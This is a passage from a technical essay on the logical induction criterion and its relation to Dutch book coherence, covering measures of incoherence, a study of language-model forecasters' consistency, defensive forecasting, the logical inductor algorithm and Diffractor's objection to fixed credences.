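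Even with unlimited time, no program can have coherent credences in all arithmetical sentences and be certain of the usual axioms. If one could, we could go through the sentences in order, adding each sentence or its negation to a list so that the program's credence in the whole list stayed above zero. This mechanical procedure would produce a consistent set of sentences that settled every arithmetical question. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in the stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, rules that out.

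NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, however, and typical ones may be easy. To check its credences in the six outcomes of a die roll, an agent only has to make sure that none is negative and that they add up to 1. Forming coherent credences can also be much easier than checking an arbitrary list of them. An agent could imagine a thousand scenarios and use the fraction in which a sentence is true as its credence in that sentence. Its credences would then automatically be coherent for sentences combined with "and", "or" and "not". But if the agent becomes certain of some complicated condition, it has to find scenarios that satisfy it, and that search can itself be NP-hard.

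Bettors face the same computational obstacle as the agent. A Dutch book is a list of stakes, but confirming that it loses the agent money under every combination of outcomes can take as long as checking whether the agent's credences are coherent. A bettor with limited computing power may therefore miss some Dutch books.

### Degrees of incoherence

An agent that can't be fully coherent might still try to be less incoherent. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed measuring incoherence by the loss that a bettor can guarantee against the agent. Doubling the stakes doubles this loss, so they divided it by a measure of the size of the bets.

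The first agent has credence 1/3 in heads and 1/3 in not-heads, and the second has credence 0.49 in each. The third has credence 0.2 in each of three candidates, exactly one of whom will win an election. The bettor buys one bet on each possibility from each agent, and each bet pays 1 if it wins.

| | 1/3, 1/3 | 0.49, 0.49 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed loss | 0.333 | 0.020 | 0.400 |
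| Loss per unit staked | 0.167 | 0.010 | 0.133 |
| Loss per unit the bettor pays | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.667 |

The agent with credences of 0.49 is much less exploitable than the others on either measure. But the agent with credences of 1/3 is more incoherent than the agent with credences of 0.2 if one divides the sure loss by the total stakes, and less incoherent if one divides it by what the bettor pays. The meaning of "less exploitable" therefore depends on how one measures the bets.

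Even with a fixed measure, reducing the guaranteed loss doesn't always improve an agent's beliefs. The agent with credences of 1/3 could become fully coherent by moving to 1 and 0, but if the coin is fair, this would raise its average squared error from 0.556 to 1. Moving directly towards 1/2 and 1/2 is better. At 0.4 and 0.4, the guaranteed loss falls from 0.333 to 0.20 and the squared error from 0.556 to 0.52, whichever way the coin lands. At 0.49 and 0.49, the loss is 0.02 and the squared error about 0.50. Julia Staffel uses measures of incoherence in her theory of how far imperfect thinkers fall short of ideal rationality. She and Glauber De Bona argued that approximating coherence is worthwhile because an agent that approaches it in a suitable way is sure to benefit.

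To take such a route, the agent has to know which coherent credences to move towards, and finding them may be as hard as checking for coherence. If it repairs one conflict at a time, each repair can create a new conflict. For example, the agent with credence 0.5 in rain, 0.4 in wind, 0.8 in at least one of them and 0.2 in both can remove the conflict among these credences by raising its credence in rain to 0.6. But if its credence in no rain is 0.5, its credences in rain and no rain will then add up to 1.1. A bettor can still guarantee a profit of 0.10, the same as before the repair.

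### Betting against language models

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured guaranteed losses for forecasters that used language models to estimate the probabilities of future events. The forecasters were built on eight models, none of them still at the frontier. The researchers checked the forecasts against ten logical rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. For each rule, most forecasters answered 500 sets of related questions, drawn from prediction markets and news articles, with every question asked separately. The researchers treated the answers as the prices of an automated market maker with a $1 subsidy and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation allow a profit of about 0.01, which they used as the threshold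 for a violation. By their formula, probabilities of 1/3 and 1/3 allow about 0.12, and probabilities of 0.49 and 0.49 only about 0.0004. OpenAI's o1-mini reached the threshold on 58 percent of the negation pairs from prediction markets and 52 percent of those from news articles.

Forecasters that allowed larger guaranteed profits also tended to be less accurate. Across all ten checks, the correlation between profit and Brier score was 0.62 on the prediction-market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. It was much stronger for a check on conditional probabilities (0.92 and 0.71), but for negation it was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. They also adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to remove conflicts a bettor could exploit. This made the answers more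 consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. A forecaster could pass several of the checks, including negation, by answering 50 percent to every question.

### Limiting the bettor

A graded measure still allows the bettor to know every theorem, and against such a bettor the agent with worse credences can lose less. Suppose one agent has credence 0.1 that each of many remote digits of π is a 7, and a second agent is certain that none of them is, though neither has calculated the digits. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the second agent loses less per claim on average.

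| | Credence 0.1 | Credence 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor who has calculated every digit | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Bettor who buys every bet without calculating | 0 | 0.10 |

The bettor who has calculated the digits takes 0.90 from the first agent whenever the digit is a 7 and 0.10 whenever it isn't. She takes 1 from the second agent when the digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise. The second agent does better by this measure, even though its certainty is baseless. The bettor who hasn't calculated anything makes money only from the second agent, so losses to that bettor show which credences are unreasonable.

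This supports a different response, which is to restrict who counts as a bettor. Hacking restricted her knowledge to what the agent knows. Garrabrant and colleagues instead restrict her computing power, counting only betting strategies that an efficient algorithm can produce. Their restriction avoids Eells's objection, since a bettor may profit from an incoherence that the agent has missed if she can find it with little computation. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 that a slow program will output 0 and credence 0.7 that it will output 1. A bettor can sell the agent both bets for 1.40 and never pay back more than 1. She doesn't have to run the program, because she only needs to know that it can't give both outputs.

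Limiting bettors' computing power can't protect the agent's credence in any single claim. Even a very short betting program can have the right digit of π written into it and take the agent's money without calculating anything. But no program can store the answers to an endless series of claims, so it has to compute them, which the limit on its time may prevent. A bounded agent will therefore lose some bets to efficient bettors, and the most it can aim for is that no such bettor's winnings grow without limit.

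## The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues make this aim precise by treating a bounded agent as a market that posts new prices every day, forever. As in the classical argument, the agent must buy or sell at the prices it posts. Roughly, the agent meets their criterion if no efficient betting program can make unlimited gains from it while risking only a limited amount.

### Markets and deductive processes

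A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1, which represents the agent's credence in that sentence on that day. The prices record what the agent currently believes, as opposed to what it could work out. Someone who knows that 1 + 1 is even may still have to count before she can say whether a long string of 1s adds up to an even number. The prices on a given day needn't be coherent.

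A deductive process is a computable procedure that adds sentences, such as newly proved theorems, to a growing list. The list on day n, written Dₙ, is finite, and sentences are never removed from it. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the list could also include sentences reporting the pixels of a webcam image, so that the agent would learn from observation as well as from proof.

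To value bets that the list has not yet settled, the criterion uses "worlds", each of which assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is propositionally consistent if it respects "and", "or" and "not". For example, "A and B" must be true exactly when A and B are both true. The worlds plausible on day n are the propositionally consistent ones in which every sentence on the list Dₙ is true.

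Let A be the claim that a slow program outputs 0, and B the claim that it outputs 1. At first, both are true in some plausible worlds, because the form of the two sentences doesn't show that they conflict. Adding "A and B are not both true" to the list rules out those worlds. Once the list includes the program's actual output, only one combination of truth values for A and B remains.

### Traders

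A trader is a bettor in the form of a program. For each day it produces a trading strategy, which is an order to buy or sell shares in a finite number of sentences. A share is worth 1 if its sentence is true and 0 if it is false. In one of the paper's examples, a trader makes these trades:

| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.90 | buy 4 shares |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 0.05 | sell 3 shares |
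| Goldbach's conjecture | 0.98 | sell 1 share |

The trader pays 3.60 and receives 1.13, a net cost of 2.47. In worlds where 1 + 1 = 2, it makes a profit of 0.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 1.53 if the conjecture is false.

In general, the strategy for day n has the form

Tₙ = ξ₁(φ₁ − p₁) + … + ξₖ(φₖ − pₖ),

where φᵢ is the value of a share in the i-th sentence, pᵢ is its price that day, and ξᵢ is the number of shares to buy, with negative numbers for sales. Each term is worth zero at the market's own prices, so every trade is fair by the agent's credences.

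The numbers ξᵢ can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. For example, without knowing what a sentence means, a trader might compare its price with that of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one in proportion to the gap. If the prices are 0.5 and 0.6, the trader trades 0.1 of a share each way and gains 0.01 in every plausible world.

The criterion covers only efficiently computable traders, which can write out the strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as 5n³. These steps don't include calculating the prices, which the market supplies.

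### Exploitation

Adding up a trader's orders through day n and valuing them in a world W gives its net worth in that world, W(T₁ + … + Tₙ). The trader exploits the market, relative to a deductive process, if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day and W is plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. In words, there is a fixed amount that the trader never stands to lose more than, on any day and in any world that is plausible that day, but there is no such limit on what it may gain.

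Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, and a trader buys one share every day. The proof appears on the list on day 10.

| After day | Net worth if the sentence is false | Net worth if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 9 | −4.50 | +4.50 |
| 10 | no longer plausible | +5.00 |
| 1,000 | no longer plausible | +500.00 |

The trader never has more than 4.50 at risk, and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. If the deductive process never settled the sentence, the same purchases wouldn't count as exploitation, because the possible loss would grow by 0.50 every day.

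A trader can also exploit a market by buying shares that never pay out. Suppose Peano arithmetic can prove "φ or ψ" but can't prove either sentence alone. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 0.20 and 10 shares of ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 and the trader is at least 5 ahead. If the trader can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the market.

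In an early draft of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a share as a note that pays $1 when its sentence is proved. By that description, this trader would never receive any money. The agent's prices are still faulty, even if it would be odd to say that the agent has lost money. It sells the pair for 0.50, although by the rules of "or" the pair is worth at least as much as "φ or ψ", which the agent knows to be true. Ramsey had this kind of conflict in mind, where an agent gives two values to the same thing, and it doesn't depend on anyone collecting the money.

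A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor by giving an algorithm that sets the market's prices.

### How the standard differs from the classical one

| | Dutch book standard | Logical induction criterion |
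|---|---|---|
| Bettor's risk | none | any limited amount |
| What the agent must avoid | a single sure loss | possible losses without limit |
| Bettors that count | anyone who knows the prices | traders that run in polynomial time |
| Outcomes that count | all logically possible ones | worlds that are plausible so far |

The classical standard allows a credence of 0.99 that a fair coin will land heads. Because traders may take risks, the logical induction criterion rules out similar mistakes about mathematics. Suppose an agent has credence 0.99, on each day n, that the digit of π in position 10ⁿ is even. A trader sells the agent a bet on one of these claims for 0.99, waits for the deductive process to settle it, then sells another. If half of these digits are even, as seems likely, the trader loses 0.01 about half the time and gains 0.99 the other half. Its winnings therefore grow without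 limit, even though it sells each bet without knowing how it will turn out.

The limit on losses keeps this permission from being too generous. Someone who doubles her stake after every loss will eventually come out ahead even on a fair coin, if she can borrow without limit. Now suppose a sentence's price swings between 0.40 and 0.60 forever. A trader that repeatedly buys one share at the low price and sells it at the high price gains 0.20 each time with at most 0.40 at risk, so it exploits the market. Another trader buys 10 shares in the first swing, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. It earns money faster, but its net worth could fall to −4, then −38, then −378. If it keeps raising its stakes this way, its possible losses have no limit, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market.

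The requirement that gains be unbounded is more contestable, since the gains only have to be plausible. Suppose the deductive process never settles some sentence, and the agent's price for it is 0.50 on the first day and halves each day after. A trader that buys one share a day spends less than 1 in total. In the plausible worlds where the sentence is true, its net worth rises without limit, so it exploits the market even if the sentence is false and the shares are worthless.

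Counting such gains means requiring that an agent never approach certainty about a claim that can be neither proved nor disproved. This is a substantive view about evidence, and there is a respectable case against it. As Garrabrant and colleagues report, Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that confidence in a generalization about all numbers should approach certainty as the agent sees more of its instances. An agent that did this for a generalization it could never prove would be exploitable.

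Tolerating finite losses is easier to defend, since no bounded agent can avoid them all. But the criterion does not limit how large the losses can be. An agent could lose a billion dollars to one trader and two billion to the next, and still be a logical inductor if each trader's gains eventually stopped growing. So no finite record of an agent's prices could show that it violates the criterion.

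Using plausible worlds also allows a program to check whether a trader is within its limit. The program goes through the combinations of truth values for the finitely many sentences involved, though this may take a long time. If only logically consistent worlds counted, no program could make this check, because no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems. Suppose a trader buys a share every day in a different theorem, each with a proof ten times as long as the last. If only consistent worlds counted, this trader would never be at risk, however many unproved claims it held. With plausible worlds, it has to wait for some of its claims to be proved before it can safely buy more.

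Like Garber's theory, the criterion treats propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", specially, but Eells's objection to Garber has less force here. Propositional consistency determines how to value a trader's holdings, but the agent's own prices can violate it on any given day. When the deductive process works with a theory such as Peano arithmetic, it also has to list the axioms for "every" and "some", so the standard eventually covers simple truths such as "everything red is red".

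### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

The formulas for ξᵢ may use only prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and a form of division that never divides by zero. Any formula built from these is continuous, so a trader's order can't jump when a price changes slightly.

The reason is that sentences can refer to the market's own prices. Gödel's method can be used to construct a sentence χ that is true if and only if its price today is below 0.50. At a price of 0.49, χ is true and a share is worth 1, while at 0.50, χ is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought below 0.50 and sold at 0.50 or above would gain at least 0.50 per share at any price the agent could choose. By doing this with a new sentence of this kind every day, the trader would exploit every market, so no agent could meet the criterion.

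A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must trade nothing at some price in between. Suppose it buys one share of χ at prices up to 0.49, sells one at prices from 0.51, and in between buys (0.50 − p)/0.01 shares at price p, where a negative amount is a sale. At 0.499 it buys a tenth of a share and gains about 0.05. At 0.4999 it buys a hundredth of a share and gains about 0.005. At exactly 0.50 it doesn't trade. The agent can therefore make its loss as small as it likes by choosing a price close enough to 0.50.

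In their early draft, Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity condition as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices. This restricts a trader little on ordinary sentences, since it can make the switch from buying to selling very steep. The condition is still a concession, because a person who could read the agent's price exactly could switch from buying to selling at a precise threshold. They argue that something like it is necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself. Continuity may not be the only way to achieve this. They suggest, for example, hiding the prices and letting traders draw random verdicts of "true" or "false" with the probabilities that the market assigns.

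### Which bettors should count

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it has convenient closure properties. Running two polynomial-time procedures one after the other still takes polynomial time, so a trader can follow another trader's strategy, keep accounts and limit its stakes, and still run in polynomial time. The framework doesn't depend on this choice. With a stricter limit, such as n² steps, the agent would miss more patterns but could run faster.

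Polynomial time is only a rough guide to what is feasible. A trader that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n counts as efficient, although it could need more than 10³⁰ steps on day 2, while one that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps doesn't count, although it needs fewer than three on day 10,000. The limit also grows with n, so what a trader can calculate depends on how the claims are spaced. On day n, a trader can calculate the digit of π in position n, because known methods find it in polynomial time, but as far as anyone knows it can't calculate the digit in position 10ⁿ.

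A trader with much more computing time can still take unlimited money from a logical inductor, and the sentence χ shows that this is unavoidable. Any market is computable, so a trader with enough time can run the market's program and learn today's price of χ before writing its order. It can then order the purchase or sale of one share. The size of this order is a fixed number that doesn't vary with the price, so it satisfies the continuity condition. Each trade gains at least 0.50, and the trader limits its risk by waiting for the deductive process to settle one such sentence before betting on the next.

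No computable agent can therefore be safe from every computable bettor, so a standard that agents can meet has to exclude some bettors. The same reasoning shows that a logical inductor for arithmetic can't run in polynomial time, since an efficient trader could then calculate its prices and exploit it. The agent must be able to do more computation than the bettors it is protected against.

Limiting traders to polynomial time changes the meaning of the classical stipulation that the bettor knows no more than the agent. A bettor with a larger computer profits from something the agent hasn't worked out, and can be excluded for the same reason as someone who has already seen the coin. But the criterion also excludes some bettors with no more computing power than the agent. Because the agent has more computing power than any trader that counts, it may have had time to find a pattern in its own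 mistakes that no such trader can use, and the criterion doesn't penalize it for missing that pattern. Some restriction on bettors is therefore principled, but the choice of polynomial time is a matter of convenience. The criterion is also a poor guarantee of safety for an agent that will actually bet against a bigger computer.

The limit on computing power also allows Demski's fluid updates, since a trader can contain the market's entire program and still lack the time to run it. Traders can buy on one day and sell on another, so the criterion restricts the whole sequence of prices, including how they change, without prescribing an updating rule.

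### The authors' claim

Garrabrant and colleagues call their criterion a weakening of the Dutch book standard, but they defend it mainly by showing that it implies other desirable properties, rather than by arguing that losing money is irrational. They collected 17 properties that people have wanted in a reasoner that is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm to have just two, computability and approximate non-exploitability, and proved that ten more follow. From this they conclude that the criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning".

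This argument depends on how desirable the ten properties are, not on whether a guaranteed loss is a fault of belief. Most of the properties concern what happens in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people can disagree about how well the algorithm achieves a property that holds only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly. Of the remaining properties, Gaifman's is incompatible with the others, and the algorithm lacks the two that concern the use of limited resources, which are running efficiently and directing thought to the claims that matter for a decision. For example, someone who wanted its opinion on Goldbach's conjecture by next week could not make it concentrate on that question.

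## Algorithms that no efficient bettor can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues meet their criterion with an algorithm that begins each day by calculating what a large collection of traders would order at every possible price. It then posts prices at which their combined orders can earn almost nothing. It can do this because each trader's order is a formula based on the price, and the algorithm receives that formula before it sets the price.

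### A price that one trader can't beat

Suppose a single trader trades shares in a single sentence. At price p it orders 3 − 5p shares, where a negative order is a sale.

| Price | Order | Gain if the sentence is true | Gain if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | buy 2 | +1.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.50 | buy 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.60 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | sell 1.5 | −0.15 | +1.35 |

The agent should post 0.60, because the trader then doesn't trade. Some traders trade at every price. For example, a trader that orders 2 − p shares at price p buys at every price from 0 to 1. The agent posts 1 against this trader, which then pays 1 for a share that can't be worth more. The agent posts 0 against a trader that sells at every price.

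Garrabrant and colleagues cover all these cases with one function, which adds the trader's order ξ(p) to the price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

fix(p) = max(0, min(1, p + ξ(p))).

Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the trader can't gain at any price the function leaves unchanged. At such a price, the trader is either not trading, buying at 1 or selling at 0. For the trader in the table, fix(0.60) = 0.60.

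Most traders deal in several sentences at once. Let p be the price of A and q the price of not-A, and suppose a second trader orders 1 − p − q shares of each, buying both when the prices sum to less than 1 and selling both when they sum to more. If the first trader deals in A, the two traders' combined orders are 4 − 6p − q shares of A and 1 − p − q shares of not-A. Both orders are zero only when p is 0.60, the price at which the first trader stops trading, and q is 0.40, because the second trader stops only when the two prices are coherent and sum to 1.

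With more sentences, the function adjusts all their prices together. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous function of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. The algorithm needs traders' orders to vary continuously with prices so that the theorem applies.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a way to find the prices, and applying the function repeatedly may not work. Against the trader in the table, the price goes from 0.50 to 1, then to 0, then back to 1, and so on forever. The algorithm therefore tries lists of fractions as prices, one list at a time. On day n, it accepts the first list for which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ from its order, whichever sentences are true.

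If the algorithm tries fractions in order of their denominators, it stops at 1/2 on day 1, because the trader could gain only 0.25 at that price and the limit is 0.50. On day 5 the limit is about 0.03, and only prices from about 0.585 to 0.610 meet it, so the search continues to 3/5. The limits 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1, so the trader's total gain never exceeds 1.

### Forecasting as self-defence

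Statisticians had used the same idea for forecasting, in response to a counterexample by Philip Dawid. A forecaster is calibrated if, of the claims given credence p, a fraction p turn out true. No forecaster who follows a deterministic rule can be calibrated on every sequence of events. In Dawid's example, an event happens on a given day exactly when the forecaster gives it a probability below 0.5, so it always happens after a forecast below 0.5 and never after any other.

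Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra got around this in 1998 by having the forecaster draw each forecast at random. An opponent who sets the outcome may know the odds of each forecast but not which one the forecaster will draw. This lets the forecaster become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes.

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) showed that the forecaster can also keep to definite forecasts if the bettor's stakes must vary continuously with the price. Before each forecast, the bettor announces how much he would stake at every price. The forecaster chooses a price at which he would stake nothing, or chooses 1 or 0 if there isn't one. The bettor's capital then never grows, whatever the outcomes. On Dawid's sequence, the forecasts approach 0.5, and a bettor whose stakes vary continuously can't distinguish sharply between forecasts just below and just above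 0.5.

*Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Takemura with first proving a version of this result in 2004 and derives it from a lemma by Leonid Levin. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the method to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes, which requires a fixed-point theorem, as logical induction does. In the randomized version in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), a random number generator acts as a separate player and picks the actual forecast. Apart from a small error, any money the bettor makes is due to bad luck in the draw.

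*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes defensive forecasting as bookkeeping that corrects past mistakes. The forecasts don't come from a theory of what causes the events, so their quality depends on which mistakes the bettor can exploit.

Suppose the forecaster only has to keep the average forecast close to the average outcome. Perdomo and Recht show that it can do this by simply repeating the previous outcome, with probability 1 or 0. If an event happens every other day, and the first forecast is wrong, the result looks like this:

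| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The averages agree exactly, but every forecast is as wrong as it could be. A bettor would make a lot of money by betting against the forecasts on the days when they are near 1.

Vovk and colleagues built a forecaster to withstand that more demanding kind of bettor. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which uses the share of ones so far. When the random bits were followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, its forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change. After the second, they began to rise but paused around 0.5.

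Vovk and colleagues describe a method for producing forecasts that obey a given law of probability. They take a betting strategy that would make money if the forecasts violated the law, and choose forecasts that defend against it. The logical induction algorithm defends against every efficient strategy at once, and the claims it prices may take a very long time to settle, or may never settle.

### Keeping traders within a budget

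The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one and sets prices against the combination. This would fail if a trader could lose without limit, because those losses could cancel out another trader's gains. The algorithm can't determine in advance which traders' losses will stay bounded, so a subroutine called the budgeter caps every trader's losses.

Before each order, the budgeter compares the trader's possible loss on that order with its remaining budget in every world that is plausible that day. The remaining budget in each world accounts for the trader's earlier gains and losses there. If the loss would exceed the remaining budget in any of these worlds, the budgeter scales the order down until it fits in all of them. The scaled order still varies continuously with the day's prices, so the fixed-point argument still applies.

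Suppose a trader with a budget of 10 buys a new sentence every day at 0.50, doubling its order each time. The deductive process settles none of these sentences.

| Day | Shares ordered | Possible loss on the order | Budget left in the worst case | Shares allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

From day 4 the budgeter permanently blocks this trader, because the trader's original orders would already have put 14 at risk, more than its budget. The block remains even if all the trader's sentences later turn out to be true.

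The algorithm also includes copies of the same trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The copy with a budget of 15 would place its full order on day 3. A trader that exploits the market has, by definition, some limit on its possible losses, so a copy with a large enough budget can trade exactly as the original does.

### A firm made of every trader

Another subroutine, the trading firm, combines all these copies. To include every efficient trader, it lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program produces a valid order within its limit on a given day, the firm uses that order. Otherwise that trader makes no trade that day. The firm starts with the first trader on the list and adds one more each day.

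The firm gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. If Bₙ(k, b) is that copy's order on day n, the firm's order is

Fₙ = Σ 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ Bₙ(k, b), summed over all k and b.

There are infinitely many budgets, but the algorithm can calculate a size above which a budget no longer affects the day's order. The firm can therefore add up the weights of all larger budgets and write its order as a finite formula.

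The weights also limit the firm's losses. The budgets, each multiplied by its weight, add up to 2, so the firm can never lose more than 2 in any plausible world. But if any trader on the list could make unlimited gains with limited risk, the firm could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.

On day n of the algorithm, the firm turns past prices into a formula for its order, and the subroutine that sets prices searches for prices at which that order can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ. The firm's total gain therefore stays below 1, which means it cannot exploit the prices. If any efficient trader could exploit them, the firm could too, so no efficient trader can.

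The proof also gives a limit on what each trader can win. Consider the third trader on the list with a budget of 5. Its weight is 2⁻⁸, or 1/256. The firm's net worth is at least 1/256 of this copy's net worth, minus the 2 that the other copies might lose, and it is always below 1. The copy's net worth must therefore stay below 3 × 256, or 768. (The firm ignores the third trader for the first two days, so anything the trader earned then comes on top.)

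For the hundredth trader with the same budget, the limit is about 10³². The algorithm's protection against most traders is therefore real but far too weak to matter in practice.

### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for the algorithm, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. For 20 sentences, the search for prices alone can involve more than 10⁴⁰ lists of prices in whole hundredths, and checking one list can mean going through about a million combinations of truth and falsity.

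By contrast, the forecasters that Perdomo and Recht survey find each price by binary search, repeatedly halving the range that must contain it. If the bets are suitably scaled, the average error these forecasters control is at most 1/√T after T forecasts, or 0.01 after 10,000. They are much faster because they must withstand a much smaller class of bettors and because they learn each outcome before making the next forecast.

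No computable guarantee of this kind is possible for logical inductors over theories such as Peano arithmetic. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, such as 0.01, and output a day after which the agent's credence in the sentence would stay above 0.99 if the sentence were provable. One could then decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do, by running two searches in parallel. The first looks for a proof. The second tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the program's output on which the credence is still too low.

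No program can take any sentence and margin of error and name a day after which a logical inductor's credence in the sentence stays within that margin of its limit. If a program could, we could run two searches at once, one for a proof of the sentence and one for a margin small enough to show that the limit is below 1. If the sentence is provable, the limit is 1 and only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the limit is below 1, say 0.97, and the second search eventually succeeds. Together the searches would decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do for a theory such as Peano arithmetic. This applies to every logical inductor for such a theory. How running time trades off against speed of convergence is an open question.

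The algorithm is therefore a proof that the criterion can be met, not a practical method. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way to handle unproved statements, which are a problem for programs such as FairBot. These programs act on a statement only if they can prove it within a fixed budget, so they treat likely and unlikely unproved statements alike.

### Many algorithms and no finite test

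Different choices in the construction produce different logical inductors. Traders listed earlier have more influence, so changing their order can change the early prices a great deal. The algorithm also gives credence 0 to every sentence that doesn't appear in that day's orders, so early on it may give credence 0 to both a sentence and its negation.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two computable markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. They call this closure under finite perturbations. In their example, a logical inductor remains one even if every credence is set to 0 on day 23.

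To see why, suppose a trader could exploit the altered market. One could write the altered prices for day 23 into the trader's program and let it trade on the original market as if those had been the prices. It would place the same orders as before, and only the amounts it paid on day 23 would differ. A finite difference on one day can't make its gains limited or its risk unlimited, so the adapted trader would exploit the original market.

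No finite record of an agent's prices can show whether the agent meets the criterion. Whatever the prices were for the first million days, the whole sequence meets the criterion if a logical inductor sets the prices from then on, and violates it if every price from then on is 0.50. Finding out whether an agent meets the criterion therefore requires examining its program.

The limit of 768 in the earlier example therefore comes from the algorithm's construction and not from the criterion, which doesn't limit the size of finite losses.

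### Holding the final credences fixed

A logical inductor's credence in each sentence converges to a limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these limiting credences are coherent. For a theory such as arithmetic, they give every theorem credence 1 and every refutable sentence credence 0. A researcher who writes under the name Diffractor showed that an agent that held these credences from the start and never changed them would still be exploitable.

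No program could post a logical inductor's limiting credences as prices, because credences that are coherent and certain of the usual axioms of arithmetic aren't computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that probabilities which only have to respect what is provable can be defined in the language of arithmetic but not computed, while those that must give every arithmetical truth probability 1 can't even be defined in it. A logical inductor avoids the problem by approaching its limiting credences through a sequence of prices that a program can compute. Diffractor's result concerns what would happen if an agent could use the limiting credences directly.

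The argument uses sentences that each state the opening digits of an endless binary sequence, which the deductive process never reveals. There are two such sentences for the first digit, four for the first two digits and 1,024 for the first ten. At each length, exactly one sentence is true and the credences add up to 1, so at least one of the 1,024 sentences about the first ten digits has a credence of at most 1/1,024.

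A trader goes through all these sentences in turn. Each day it sells whatever it holds and spends 1 on shares in the next sentence. Since the prices never change, it always sells for what it paid, and it never has more than 1 at risk.

| Digits described | Number of sentences | Highest possible price of the cheapest | Shares for 1 | Gain if that sentence is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
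| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 0.001 | 1,024 | 1,023 |

The possible gain has no limit, so the trader exploits the agent. (Diffractor's own sentences, which came from arithmetic, didn't quite have the required structure. A reader pointed this out and suggested others that do.)

The agent has made no obvious mistake. The trader puts in 1 and takes out 1 every day, so it never makes any money. Its gains exist only in worlds where an increasingly unlikely bet pays off. A logical inductor's prices, unlike the agent's fixed credences, keep changing as they approach their limits, so the trader can't count on selling its shares for what it paid. The fixed credences therefore fail the criterion while a sequence that approaches them satisfies it, even though the fixed credences already assign probability 1 to every theorem.

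Diffractor concluded that the criterion seemed too strong and considered two ways to weaken it. The first counts a trader's gains only if they are unlimited in a set of worlds with positive probability. The second requires the trader's net worth to tend to infinity in some world, whereas in Diffractor's example it is usually −1, with occasional spikes.

The same reader sketched an argument that the second change wouldn't help. A trader can spend 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each time buying shares in a more specific sentence priced at or below the amount spent. It gets at least one share each time and spends at most 1 in total. If all the sentences are true, its net worth grows steadily and without limit.

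Demski replied that he found the result puzzling but far from damning. He described a weaker criterion that, unlike the original, allows fixed credences. He claimed that the two criteria are equivalent for any algorithm that takes the list of proved sentences as input and must post non-exploitable prices whatever deductive process supplies the list. Demski reported this from memory as unpublished work. He gave Sam Eisenstat most of the credit for finding the proof and warned that the theorem might need further technical assumptions.

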